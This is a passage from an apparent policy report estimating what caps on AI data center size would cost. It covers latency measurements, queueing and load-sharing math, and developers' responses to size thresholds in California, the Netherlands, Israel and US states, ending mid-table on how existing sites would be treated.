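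Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, measured how much response times vary by region. They sent requests from seven Amazon Web Services (AWS) regions to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, in six regions. On each route, they sent 40 requests every 15 minutes for three days in August 2025, then repeated the experiment in January 2026. They collected over 900,000 samples, or about 11,500 per route in each round. The prompts had fewer than ten tokens and took almost no time to process, so differences in the time to first token came mostly from network travel and queueing.

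Median delay was lowest when requests stayed in their own region, and it generally grew with distance. But in London, Northern Virginia and Oregon, even local requests were sometimes very slow, and users there had the lowest 95th-percentile delay (the time that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed) when they sent their requests to another continent. London was slower during the local daytime, while Oregon had no daily pattern. Mumbai's response times for requests from London were fairly steady, and at some hours its slow responses were faster than London's own.

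In the second round, Martin and Dogar also measured how long it took to open a network connection. Those times were stable, so the slow responses probably came from queues in the busy regions. But they could only observe the service from outside, so they couldn't rule out that Amazon limited the rate of requests, used different hardware in different regions, or gave an old and cheap model low priority. The results for Haiku also may not apply to large models, which Amazon offered in fewer regions (only three had Claude Opus 4.1).

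The experiment also can't compare large sites with small ones, because each region contains several data centers of unknown size. But it suggests that a large concentration of computing doesn't guarantee short queues. Northern Virginia, which has roughly 13% of the world's data center capacity according to Qu and colleagues, was one of the three regions with slow responses.

### One pool of chips or ten separate ones

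If a company splits its chips among sites that never share work, some users will wait at a full site while chips sit idle at another. Telephone engineers worked out the size of this loss a century ago, and planning tools such as *FleetOpt* (2026) apply the same mathematics to AI chips. Suppose that a site has c slots, each of which can handle one request at a time, and that a of them are busy on average. If a request occupies its slot for S seconds on average, then

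average wait = C × S ÷ (c − a)

where C is the chance that a new request finds every slot full:

C = P ÷ (P + sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to c − 1), with P = (aᶜ/c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

The table compares ten separate sites with one shared pool that does the same work, assuming that each request takes 10 seconds and the company wants an average wait of about 0.2 seconds.

| Requests in progress at each site, on average | Slots needed at ten separate sites | Slots needed in one pool | Extra slots |
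|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 111 | 35% |
| 100 | 1,110 | 1,020 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10,200 | about 10,030 | 2% |

Separation costs less at larger sites because random swings in load grow only with the square root of the load. The number of requests in progress typically varies by about 10 (10%) at a site that averages 100, and by about 100 (1%) at a site that averages 10,000.

Forwarding requests between sites recovers most of the loss. If each of the ten sites in the first row has 12 slots instead of 15, and a full site can forward requests to any site with a free slot, the 120 slots behave like a single pool with an average wait of less than 0.02 seconds. Roughly a quarter of the requests are forwarded. If travel adds 0.2 seconds to each of those, the average delay rises by another 0.05 seconds, to about 0.07 seconds. This is well below the target, and the company avoids 30 of the 39 extra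 slots. The delay would be even lower for sites within a few hundred kilometres of each other, since the trip between them takes only a few milliseconds.

Real services need more slack than these figures suggest. The formula assumes a particular mix of short and long requests, and *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) warns that queues get much worse when a few requests are extremely long. The example also assumes that every site always has current information about which others have room. Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, simulated routing to the data centers with the cleanest electricity. How often the service met its speed targets depended on how frequently the routers received updates on each site's load. The carbon savings shrank as the whole system got busier, and load sharing has the same limit because it can't help when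 every site is full.

### Load sharing in practice

Xia and colleagues built SkyLB, also known as SkyWalker, to share work between continents. A request first reaches a load balancer in the user's region, which sends it to a local copy of the model if one has room. Otherwise, the balancer forwards the request to the balancer of another region that has room and a short queue. That second balancer chooses the copy, so no balancer has to track every copy in the world.

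SkyLB also holds each request until a copy of the model can start on it. Ordinary load balancers assign each request as soon as it arrives, but a copy with a short queue may be busy for a long time, because nobody can predict how long an answer will be.

In the main cost test by Xia and colleagues, the US had three times as many active users as Europe or Asia. Nine copies of the model that shared work across regions handled as much traffic as twelve that served only their own regions, a saving of 25%. Forwarding a request to another region added at most 200 ms of delay. In a record of real chatbot conversations, the load within single regions varied by a factor of 2.9 to 33, while the total load across five regions varied by a factor of only 1.3. Buying enough chips for the combined peak, instead of for each region's own peak, would cut the cost by 40.5%.

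The test was tiny, with one small chip for each copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers chose the uneven load themselves. More importantly, both savings are relative to regions that don't share requests, so they indicate what a company would lose if a law stopped its sites from forwarding requests to each other. A cap on size alone wouldn't do that. A company that spread its sites across time zones could gain from a split, but twenty sites in one state would all be busy at the same hours.

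Large providers already share load worldwide. When Xia and colleagues wrote, Amazon's Bedrock service forwarded requests only within a continent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) announced that customers could let Bedrock use any supported commercial region worldwide. Customers who do this save about 10%, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*. Anthropic similarly charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos 5.1 with worldwide routing and $11 if the work has to stay in the United States.

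The 10% gives a rough idea of what being able to route freely is worth, but it is a price, which may differ from the provider's cost. Some customers are legally required to keep data in one country, and providers may set the price by what those customers are willing to pay.

### The cost of moving a conversation

Moving a user to another site mid-conversation is harder because the stored state (the KV cache) is at the old site. The new site has to either get a copy or read the whole conversation again. At Anthropic's list prices for Mythos 5.1, reading 100,000 tokens afresh costs $1, compared with 2.5 cents if the stored state is available.

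Copying the state can be slow too. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens with the open model MiniMax-M2.5, Nixon and colleagues put the size of the state at 27 gigabytes, which takes 2.7 seconds to send at 10 gigabytes a second. Some newer models store much less. The Moonshot model in *Prefill-as-a-Service* needs only about 2.4 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. A link of 100 gigabits a second could carry that in about 0.2 seconds, while processing the text again takes 7.4 seconds.

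With such a model, a company could read long prompts at one site and write the answers at another. *Prefill-as-a-Service* models this setup with 32 fast chips that read prompts and 64 slower ones that mostly write answers. The transfers would use only 13% of a 100-gigabit link. Throughput would be 54% higher than with 96 of the slower chips, or about 15% higher for the same money. These results come from putting measured speeds into a formula, so a live service might do worse.

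The simpler solution is to keep each user at one site for the length of a conversation. Nixon and colleagues found that 99% of reuse happens within 15 minutes of the previous request, so after a 15-minute break the company can send the user to any site and lose little reuse. In their simulation, sending each request to the copy of the model that already held its conversation made the load only 5 to 7% less even, because there were enough one-off requests to send to the less busy copies.

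Separate sites also repeat some work for different users, because many prompts begin with the same instructions or documents. In *KVCompass*, Ling, Fang and Qian (2026) replayed almost a million ChatGPT conversations as if eight regions had served them. Between 6.6 and 21.2% of the reusable beginnings were available only in another region when the request arrived. Forwarding a request saves time if the detour is shorter than the reading time it avoids. If reading takes 0.1 ms per token, a 100 ms detour saves time once the shared beginning is longer than 1,000 tokens.

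This loss probably matters less for services with long conversations. In the production data that Toniolo and colleagues used, a service could reuse 89.4% of the input from the same user's earlier requests. Including other users' requests raised that to only 89.7%.

### Copies of every model, and distance to users

Each site needs complete copies of the models it serves. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the alternative of splitting one copy across a chain of distant servers. Every new token must pass through the whole chain, so with three servers, each with a round trip of 50 ms, a 1,000-token answer would take 150 seconds longer.

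Popular models need many copies anyway, so the burden of offering every model at a site comes from the rarely used ones. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, over 400 models were active on the busiest days, many of them with long gaps between requests. If each model needs at least one eight-chip server, a site has to set aside more than 3,200 chips to offer them all.

For each cap, the table shows this burden and the spare capacity a site would need if it shared no work. The second column comes from the queueing formula above, on the assumption that every chip handles ten long conversations at once, all with the same model.

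| Cap | Spare slots needed without sharing | Share of the site that 400 rare models would take up |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips (0.02 MW) | about 8% | Room for only two of them |
| 5 MW | about 0.1% | 84% |
| 50 MW | less than 0.1% | 8% |
| 200 MW | less than 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 GW | less than 0.1% | 0.4% |

A company with 5 MW sites would keep each rarely used model at only two or three of them. Forwarding requests to those sites adds tens of milliseconds within a continent. Random bursts in demand add almost no cost at sites of 5 MW and above, at least for popular models. Surges across all users at once do require spare chips, but a single campus would need them too.

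A cap might also bring sites closer to users, but the gain in speed would be small. Replacing a campus 2,000 km away with a site 100 km away saves about 23 ms, based on Qu and colleagues' figures. A model that writes 40 tokens a second takes 25 ms to write just one. The saving matters more for uses such as robot control, but companies can already build small sites for those.

Reliability may be a bigger advantage. If a company wants to keep its full service running when any one site fails, it needs one spare site. That is 5% extra with twenty 50 MW sites, but a whole second campus if everything stands in one place. (Most hyperscalers already have several campuses, so their real saving would be smaller.)

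### What free choice of location saves

Most AI work can run far from its users, so companies can build data centers where power and land are cheap. Qu and colleagues estimate what this is worth in 2030. Their model covers construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, over 240,000 high-voltage power lines, and the world's gas and fibre networks. If a data center would face a long wait for a grid connection, the model moves it to a better site and routes the work there, within the 100 ms limit.

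In the scenario with slow growth in AI, construction costs fall from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt of computing equipment, not counting the chips. Across all scenarios, the saving is 44 to 47% on construction and 17 to 20% on energy, and over 95% of the delayed capacity gets connected. The need for fast replies is a weak constraint, since halving the latency limit to 50 ms raises the share of capacity that remains delayed by only about 3%.

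A saving of $8.10 per watt comes to $8.1 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI's factor for converting building costs to yearly costs puts this at about $1.05 billion a year, or 12% of the campus's yearly cost to own and run. Splitting the same campus into twenty 50 MW sites costs about $216 million a year, so location can matter much more than the number of sites. But the $8.10 is close to a best case, because it compares the new locations with crowded ones where each data center has to build its own power plant.

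Qu and colleagues leave out data security and the political risks of depending on computing in another country. Good locations also run out in their model, where Canada takes 47% of the relocated capacity if AI grows slowly but only 29% if it grows fast. The model doesn't include site size, so it can't show whether a cap would ease or worsen this shortage.

The cost of a size limit probably depends on how the law defines a site. A company could build twenty 50 MW sites around the same Canadian hydroelectric dam and keep most of the saving from building there, unless the law counted neighbouring sites as one, as the Senate's moratorium bill does.

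## How developers responded to size thresholds already adopted

Several governments already apply stricter rules to data centers above a certain size, so there is some evidence of how developers would respond to a facility cap. Developers have built just below the threshold, moved elsewhere or asked for exemptions. They can also split a project among several sites. The cost estimates for a cap depend mostly on splitting, but there is little direct evidence of it so far.

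| Place | Threshold | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California | 50 MW of backup generation | State license, with an exemption available up to 100 MW |
| Netherlands | More than 10 hectares and 70 MW | No new sites outside a few named areas |
| Israel (proposed) | 200 MW | No new grid connection |
| New York | 50 MW | One-year halt on new sites |
| Montgomery County | 25 MW | County rule adds up grouped facilities |
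| Maine (vetoed) | 20 MW | Never took effect |

Most of these thresholds are closest to the 50 MW cap, and Israel's matches the 200 MW cap. They offer almost no evidence about caps of 16 chips or 1 GW.

### California filings just under 100 MW

In California, the owner of a data center needs permission for its backup generators as well as its buildings. Dozens of diesel or gas engines on one site count as a thermal power plant, and the California Energy Commission licenses all such plants of 50 MW or more. The owner of a plant between 50 and 100 MW can ask for an exemption, and needs only local permits if the commission finds that the project would do no substantial harm to the environment or to energy resources. This gives data center developers a reason to keep their backup generators under 100 MW in total.

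The table lists six projects whose developers applied for the exemption. Five are in the city of Santa Clara, and the sixth is a Microsoft project in nearby San Jose. The figures for the Microsoft project come from *San Jose Data Center*, an entry in CEQAnet, the state's database of environmental reviews.

| Project | Capacity on file | Combined rating of all generators |
|---|---|---|
| Laurelwood | 99 MW | 168 MW |
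| Microsoft San Jose | 99 MW | 103 MW |
| Walsh | 98 MW | 98 MW |
| Sequoia | 96.5 MW | Not listed |
| Vantage CA3 | 96 MW | 121 MW |
| Mission College | 78.1 MW | 109 MW |

Economists call this kind of clustering "bunching." Five out of six projects here are at 96 MW or above, compared with about one in twelve if they were spread evenly between 50 and 100 MW. These aren't all the filings, though. Even a complete set would exclude plants above 100 MW, which don't qualify for the exemption, so it couldn't show how many developers accepted full licensing to build something bigger.

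The local grid may explain part of the clustering. According to the California Energy Commission, Sequoia has its own substation rated at 100 megavolt-amperes, which can deliver at most 100 MW. If that was a convenient size for the city's utility, developers might have stopped just short of 100 MW even without the law. But Microsoft's site has a different utility and a higher voltage, and the company still declared a maximum load of 99 MW while expecting to use only 77 MW. The rule probably explains why it chose 99 MW.

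At least four of the six projects qualified for the exemption only because the California Energy Commission measured capacity by a site's maximum load instead of adding up its generators' ratings. Laurelwood, for example, has 56 generators of 3 MW each, or 168 MW in total, but its maximum load is 99 MW and the remaining capacity is spare. Unlike the other projects' figures, Walsh's listed 98 MW is the sum of its generators' ratings. The commission gives its maximum load as 80 MW, which isn't near the threshold, so the bunching is a little weaker than the listed figures suggest.

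A facility cap would need a similar counting rule. Counting every chip on the premises would penalize owners for keeping spares. If the rule counted electrical load instead, owners could install extra chips and promise not to run them all at once. At 1.31 kW per H100, Laurelwood's load corresponds to about 76,000 H100s and its generator capacity to about 128,000.

The developers could have avoided the commission by staying under 50 MW, but none of these six did. They preferred a site of nearly 100 MW, even though the exemption was slow to get. The California Energy Commission reports that it took 11 months to approve Laurelwood's exemption and 16 months to approve CA3's. Sequoia's developer filed in August 2019, and in June 2021 the commission was still holding a hearing on whether to grant the exemption. So the developers apparently thought a second 50 MW on the same plot was worth a year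 or two of state review. The main reason may be land, since a developer who has bought a plot in Santa Clara wants to fit as much capacity on it as possible.

There is little reason to expect the same bunching from AI companies today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW AI site about as much as losing 5 MW of capacity. A company that wanted 150 MW would therefore do better to accept an extra year of licensing than to cut the site to 99 MW, unless it could build the other 51 MW elsewhere. Most of the California filings date from 2019 to 2021, before the AI boom, when a megawatt of data center capacity presumably earned much less.

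### Earlier permits and compact sites in the Netherlands

The Dutch rule, which took effect on January 1, 2024, is closer to a real facility cap because developers can't build above the threshold at all in most of the country. *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as a ban on new data centers with more than 10 hectares of land and a 70 MW connection. A few locations in two northern municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, are exempt. The country is short of suitable land and grid capacity, and opponents of large data centers complain about the strain on the grid.

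The rule doesn't apply to sites that already existed or had permission when it took effect. In March 2026, more than two years later, the Dutch Datacentra Association, an industry group, confirmed to Techzine that at least seven large data centers were under construction on earlier permits. Four of them are in Haarlemmermeer, near Schiphol airport. The country previously had three data centers of this type, used by Microsoft and Google, so the seven would more than triple the total, although the rule was meant to prevent new ones. The House of Representatives passed a motion to halt large-scale construction, but it came too late to stop these seven. Another four were waiting for a minister's decision.

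Grandfathering had a large effect here because developers collect permits years before they build. A worldwide cap with the same exemption might do little for its first few years, and companies would have a strong reason to get permits for large sites while the treaty was being negotiated. The Dutch case doesn't show whether developers would rush to get permits before a cap. They had some warning, since the government chose the policy in 2022, but Techzine doesn't give dates for the seven permits. An existing permit can also become valuable in itself. Microsoft, for example, is leasing one of the new large sites, in Amsterdam, under a permit that the restrictions don't cover.

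The Dutch ban applies only to sites that exceed both 70 MW and 10 hectares, so a developer can exceed 70 MW on a site smaller than 10 hectares. Sequoia, a four-story data center in Santa Clara, has a listed capacity of 96.5 MW on 15 acres (about 6 hectares). At the same density, a Dutch site just under 10 hectares could hold about 160 MW and still be legal almost anywhere local rules allowed it.

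Newer equipment widens the gap. The European Best Friends network's *Power and Place* (2026), a guide by six law firms, puts a conventional rack at 5 to 10 kW and the densest AI racks at 50 to 150 kW. The cooling plant, generators and substation also take up land, and the Dutch definition counts supporting activities at the same location, but a limit on land still gets looser as chips become denser. It is unclear whether any Dutch developer has used this route. Techzine describes the new sites as having up to 10 hectares and up to 70 MW, which would put all of them outside the ban, but this is probably a loose restatement of the threshold.

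The association's chairman, Stijn Grove, argues that large data centers use less energy and land than the many small ones the country would otherwise need. This could well be true if the small ones are old server rooms in office buildings. The argument is much less convincing when the choice is between one 200 MW site and three of just under 70 MW, because new sites of 50 MW and above should all be about equally efficient.

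### Israel's 200 MW cap

Israel is the only one of these places to propose a pure facility cap at one of the five cap sizes. It combined the cap with a limit on the national total, which makes the results harder to interpret.

In July 2026, Israel's Electricity Authority halted data center permits for 140 days. It had already committed 1,500 MW to data centers and had received applications for another 27,000 MW, according to Globes' *Electricity Authority halts server farm permits*. The country's average electricity use is about 9,000 MW. The halt covered sites of 8 MW or more, and 101 projects were in the queue, according to CTech's *From Ashalim to Hadera*. Eleven of the applications were for exactly 500 MW. Half of all the applications exceeded 200 MW, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Управление электроэнергии ограничит мощность новых дата-центров 200 Мв* (2026). The company Mega Or wanted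 about 1,100 MW at a former tire factory in Hadera, and another, SDS, wanted 875 MW in Nesher.

On October 19, NEWSru.co.il reported that the authority's council had decided to limit each new data center to 200 MW and all new ones together to 1,300 MW. Developers would also have to post a guarantee of 2 million shekels per megawatt, or 400 million for the largest site allowed, to deter those who reserve grid capacity without serious plans to build. The policy then went to a public hearing, and on October 25 Idan Eretz of the business daily Globes still described the size limit as part of a proposed policy. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) reported that permits had not resumed as of November 30. No developer had yet built anything under the cap, so the evidence from Israel is about plans.

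#### The regulator's case for a cap

Members of the authority's council argue that the limit will let developers build more data centers and protect the grid. If a very large data center suddenly disconnects, the grid briefly has too much power, its frequency rises, and power stations may trip and cause widespread outages.

The grid argument for a size cap is strong in Israel, where losing 1,100 MW at once would remove about 12% of the country's average demand, while losing 200 MW would remove about 2%. A cap would help less if several sites shared a line, since one fault could disconnect them all. It would help much less on a large interconnected grid like those of Europe or the eastern United States, so this isn't a general argument for a worldwide cap.

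The cap allows more data centers only in the sense of more sites. The national allowance is 1,300 MW, and Mega Or's project in Hadera would have used about 85% of it by itself. Under the cap, at least seven projects can share the allowance, which helps smaller developers but doesn't add any computing capacity. This reason for a cap would not apply if the national total were unlimited.

#### How much the cap itself would cost developers

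The national total restricts developers far more than the site cap does. If all 50 of the oversized applications shrank to 200 MW, they would still add up to 10,000 MW, nearly eight times the national allowance. About 95% of the requested capacity would have to be rejected even without a limit on each site. Blaming the site cap for the difference between the 27,000 MW of applications and what Israel eventually builds would therefore greatly overestimate the cap's cost.

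Many of the applications were never serious. Ynet's *AI boom drives 100 data center bids across Israel* mentions requests for sites linked to the furniture chain IKEA and the supermarket chain Rami Levy. SDS asked for connections of 180 to 875 MW at each of four sites, and Globes reports an estimate that only one or two of these will be built. Some developers welcomed the halt. Globes' *Regulator makes future of server farms in Israel uncertain* quotes one who complains that others got approvals "on the basis of mere promises". When applying costs almost nothing, a developer can request 500 MW before deciding how to use it.

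Chip orders are a better guide to what companies really want to build. In late November, Nvidia announced it would supply 200,000 processors to four companies in Israel. Globes puts the four companies' combined demand at 450 to 500 MW over about four years, which would fit in three 200 MW sites. Half of the processors are for SDS, which would need roughly 225 to 250 MW to run them and could split them between two of the four places where it has already applied. Nebius, a cloud company that rents its buildings, recently took up an option on another 67 MW from Mega Or. At this scale, a 200 MW cap would cost cloud companies very little. It would be a bigger problem for Mega Or, a landlord that planned around a few enormous sites.

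Three Israeli companies may already have sized a data center to fit the limit. On November 10, NEWSru.co.il reported that they had agreed to build a 900 MW gas power station with a data center of "up to 200 megawatts" beside it. They announced the project three weeks after the council's decision, and the power station could supply a much larger data center. But the companies have signed only a memorandum and need many approvals, and most of the power may be intended for the grid.

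Others tried to get around the rules or gave up. An opinion article in CTech called for the authority to open a separate track during the halt for projects that could cut their grid use at busy times by moving work elsewhere or running their own generators. The authority seems unimpressed by such ideas so far. According to Eretz, the proposed policy would let data centers have their own renewable power and batteries, but this would not move them up the queue. Baxtel, a trade website, reports that VisionWave abandoned its plans for a large Israeli data center after the halt, but doesn't mention whether the company will build in another country.

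Israel's electricity pricing also makes it hard to estimate the cost of splitting from developers' behavior there. Globes' *Nvidia exposes strains on Israel's electricity grid* (2026) explains that large data centers have no separate rate, so all customers share the cost of expanding the grid. If SDS built two sites instead of one and the grid needed more lines as a result, households would pay part of the bill. Splitting might therefore be cheap for the company even if it was expensive for the country.

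### Phases, grouped sites and exemptions in the United States

A developer could try to avoid New York's one-year halt on new data centers of 50 MW or more by building 40 MW now and adding the rest later. DC Byte, a market research firm, doubts this would work. The phases would share a plot, a grid connection and probably a planning file, so officials could easily treat them as one project.

Two separate sites of 49 MW would be harder to treat as one. By the earlier estimates, splitting a campus into 50 MW sites costs about $160 million per 100 MW, and waiting a year costs more than three times as much. A developer should prefer to split if a second suitable site is available and its permits don't take most of the year. Because some companies will simply wait out New York's one-year limit, their behavior there can't show how they would respond to a permanent cap.

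Montgomery County's 25 MW rule adds up the capacity of grouped facilities, so three neighboring data centers of 10 MW count as 30 MW. Otherwise, a company could put any number of 24 MW buildings side by side and keep almost all the savings of a large campus. To stay under the threshold, the company has to use separate sites, which at 25 MW probably adds between 2.5% (the estimate for 50 MW sites) and 10% (for 5 MW sites) to the cost of a chip-hour. If the rule ignores a second site ten kilometers away, the company can still save a little by sharing technicians and spare parts.

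Maine's legislature passed a bill with a 20 MW threshold, but the governor vetoed it because of a disagreement over whether to exempt one project. A single developer with local support can evidently determine whether a statewide rule takes effect. California's law, by contrast, includes an exemption that any developer in the eligible size range can apply for, so developers have less need to fight the rule itself.

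An international cap would probably face more of the kind of pressure seen in Maine. The countries already planning gigawatt campuses would have the most to lose, and their signatures would matter most. They might insist on exemptions for their own projects before signing. If the exemptions were generous, the cap would cost the existing leaders little and would mainly burden companies that hadn't started building.

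### Why local thresholds are a poor guide to a worldwide cap

Developers who face a local rule can leave, because most AI computing can run far from its users. Israel's proposal, for example, reserves only 300 MW of the 1,300 MW for domestic use and lets developers use the other 1,000 MW to serve customers abroad, who have little reason to care whether the chips are in Israel. Three of the four companies in Nvidia's announcement are foreign, and they could presumably install at least some of the processors elsewhere if Israeli permits took too long.

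Even modest differences between rules may influence where companies build. According to *Power and Place*, a paper by law firms, a data center must go through environmental screening if it has 50 MW of backup generation in Italy, 200 MW in Germany or 300 MW in the Netherlands. The firms warn of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies choose a country for its looser rules, but they don't give an example of a developer that moved for this reason. A company would normally care more about whether it can get power at all.

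A company will generally choose the cheapest response available to it, so its loss can be written as

loss under a local rule = the smallest of the costs of splitting, moving, waiting, getting an exemption and giving up

loss under a worldwide cap = the smallest of the same costs, without moving

A permanent cap also removes the option of waiting. Suppose a country introduces a 50 MW cap where a company has planned a one-gigawatt campus. Splitting the campus into 20 sites would cost about $216 million a year. If building it across the border costs only $100 million a year more than the original plan, the company will move. The country then loses the whole gigawatt, which makes its cap look ruinous for the industry, although the company has lost only $100 million a year and the world has lost no computing. Under a worldwide 50 MW cap, the company would pay the full $216 million a year to split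 the campus but would still build the gigawatt.

Local evidence therefore overstates how much computing would disappear under a worldwide cap, because projects that leave one place usually go to another. It also understates what each company would pay under such a cap, because moving to avoid a local limit is often cheaper than splitting a project into smaller ones.

A cloud company in a country with a cap competes against companies in countries without one, so it can't pass its added costs on to customers as it could under a worldwide cap.

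Applications and grid connections would be a bigger problem under a worldwide cap. A developer who splits a project because of a local rule competes with a few others for suitable small sites, but if every developer had to split, they would all need substations, transformers, contractors and permits at once. Israel's grid operator had 101 applications for 27,000 MW when the regulator stopped the process. A 50 MW cap would have required at least 540 applications for the same capacity, and a 5 MW cap at least 5,400. Many of Israel's applications were speculative, and a guarantee like the one the authority has proposed would reduce their number, but a low cap would still multiply the serious ones.

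The California filings may be the most useful of these cases because the developers kept their projects just under 100 MW instead of leaving an expensive place to build. Their willingness to build at that size fits the estimate that splitting a data center into sites of 50 to 200 MW adds only a few percent to costs. There is no comparable record for a 5 MW limit, where the estimated cost increase is much larger and developers would have a much stronger reason to move.

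How much a treaty resembles a local rule depends on which countries stay out. If one country with plenty of cheap power refused to sign, companies could put their largest campuses there and serve much of the world from them, as long as members still allowed chip exports to that country and imports of the output. Power would then become the main limit on how many companies could leave. The non-member would need new power plants and lines for every gigawatt of added demand, and these can take years to build. In Israel, for example, planning and building a power station takes 9 to 12 years, according to CTech. The first few companies might escape the cap cheaply, but later ones would do better to split their sites at home.

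## Planned gigawatt projects, company accounts and share prices

Only two AI data centers are known to have more than a gigawatt of power for their computing equipment, so a 1 GW cap would affect few sites today. A 50 MW cap would affect nearly every large AI project under construction. Its cost would depend on how the law treats existing sites and how long it takes to replace them.

### How many projects exceed each cap

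Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power (the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling). The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 MW, up from an estimated 946 MW in early November. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, is second at 1,037 MW. The next three have 824, 676 and 636 MW, and the five largest sites together have 28% of the total.

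The number of sites over the cap depends heavily on whether the cap is measured in power or computing capacity. Two sites exceed 1 GW of IT power, and a third (OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas) exceeds 1 GW if cooling is included. Five sites exceed 763,000 H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's records, lists 86 sites as of early September that together should reach 35.7 GW of IT power when complete. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the five largest will have between 1.5 and 2.3 GW each, led by Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Combined with the records of the smallest sites, these totals put bounds on how much planned capacity each cap would affect.

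| Cap | Sites above the cap when complete | Their share of planned capacity | Capacity that would have to go elsewhere | New sites needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | All 86 | 100% | All of it | about 4 million |
| 5 MW | All 86 | 100% | at least 35.2 GW | at least 7,000 |
| 50 MW | about 80 | about 99% | at least 31.4 GW | at least 630 |
| 200 MW | at least 14, probably several dozen | at least 60% | at least 18.5 GW | at least 93 |
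| 1 GW | at least 5 | at least 25% | at least 4.1 GW | at least 5 |

The last two columns assume that companies fill all 86 sites up to the cap. These figures are minimums because some sites will be smaller than the cap and because IT power excludes cooling.

Epoch AI generally includes American sites only if they will reach about 100 MW, so small sites are underrepresented. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. If the remaining capacity uses power about as efficiently, the five largest operating sites hold only about 13% of the world total. About one in five individual estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI also treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, so a law that counted each fenced plot separately would cover fewer sites.

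### Why announced totals overstate what companies will build

Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026), an unofficial count that is useful only as a starting point for research, lists 55 planned American campuses of at least 1 GW each, totaling 138.5 GW. That is almost four times the capacity Epoch AI expects from its 86 sites worldwide. Epoch AI's figure is lower because it counts a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished.

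Developers usually announce the final size of a campus, even when they have money and power for only the first phase. Some apply for power at several sites but intend to build at only one or two, as the Israeli applications suggest. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers" whose developers have sought power without firm construction plans.

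Construction can also fall behind schedule. The September records projected 17.9 GW of IT power by the start of December, but Epoch AI's latest total is 15.7 GW, even though Epoch has added 13 sites since September. A pause doesn't always mean that a company has abandoned a project. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, and Fairwater Wisconsin is now the largest planned site in the ranking.

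An estimate based on announcements would overstate the cost of the cap by counting data centers that nobody was going to build. Epoch AI's total would lead to an underestimate, because it includes few projects that would open after about 2028, and a permanent cap would mostly affect those later projects.

### What a year of delay costs

A gigawatt campus holds about 763,000 H100-equivalents. At the $2.40 rental price that Newkirk and colleagues use to value idle chips, a year of delay forgoes

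763,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $16.0 billion

H100 rents have risen since that price was recorded in May 2025. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 an hour in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. The transaction price is the better guide because customers often pay less than the advertised rate.

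Newer chips generate much more revenue from the same power. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. A CoreWeave site in Epoch AI's records has 12,750 B300s and 28 MW of IT power, or 2.2 kW per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt would run 325,000 to 380,000 B300s after allowing for cooling.

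For comparison, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips at a site called Colossus. The chips use more than 300 MW.

| Price used | Per chip-hour | Rental value of 1 GW for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, May 2025 | $2.40 | $16.0 billion |
| H100, transactions in October 2026 | $2.74 | $18.3 billion |
| H100, advertisements in October 2026 | $3.53 | $23.6 billion |
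| B300, late November 2026 | $10.85 | $31 to $36 billion |
| Anthropic's contract for Colossus | up to $7.80 | up to $50 billion |

The Colossus chips use about 1.4 kW each, which is close to what an H100 uses with its cooling. Many of them may therefore be older models. If so, Anthropic is paying well above the market rate to get a lot of computing power quickly.

All these figures are revenue and assume a fully rented campus. If customers rented 70% of the hours, the $18.3 billion would fall to $12.8 billion. A company that can postpone buying its chips loses less, about $5.4 billion per gigawatt in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

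It would be a mistake to multiply any of these amounts by the number of delayed campuses in the world. One late campus has little effect on the market price of computing, but if a cap delayed all of them at once, customers would compete for fewer chips and the price would rise. If supply falls by a share q, then

new price = old price × (1 − q)^(−1/e)

where e is the elasticity of demand, or the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. Suppose that supply ends up 10% below what it would have been. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price rises by 23% and the industry's total revenue by 11%. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only 5% and revenue falls by 5%. There seems to be no good measurement of this elasticity for AI computing, so it isn't even clear whether the industry as a whole would lose revenue. Customers would lose either way, since they would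 get less computing at a higher price.

### Exempting, freezing or shrinking existing sites

A gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which Epoch AI now attributes $26 billion to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, companies had spent about $502 billion on the 86 sites by September and had another $849 billion left to spend.

Much of the money already spent is sunk, meaning the owner can't get it back by changing plans. A law could exempt existing sites completely, stop them from growing, or force them to shrink to the cap. The table shows the likely effects, though the details would depend on each contract.

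| | Full grandfathering | Freeze on expansion | Forced reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | Keeps earning | Finished halls keep earning; equipment built for later phases may be wasted | Halls above the cap lose most of their value; chips can move |
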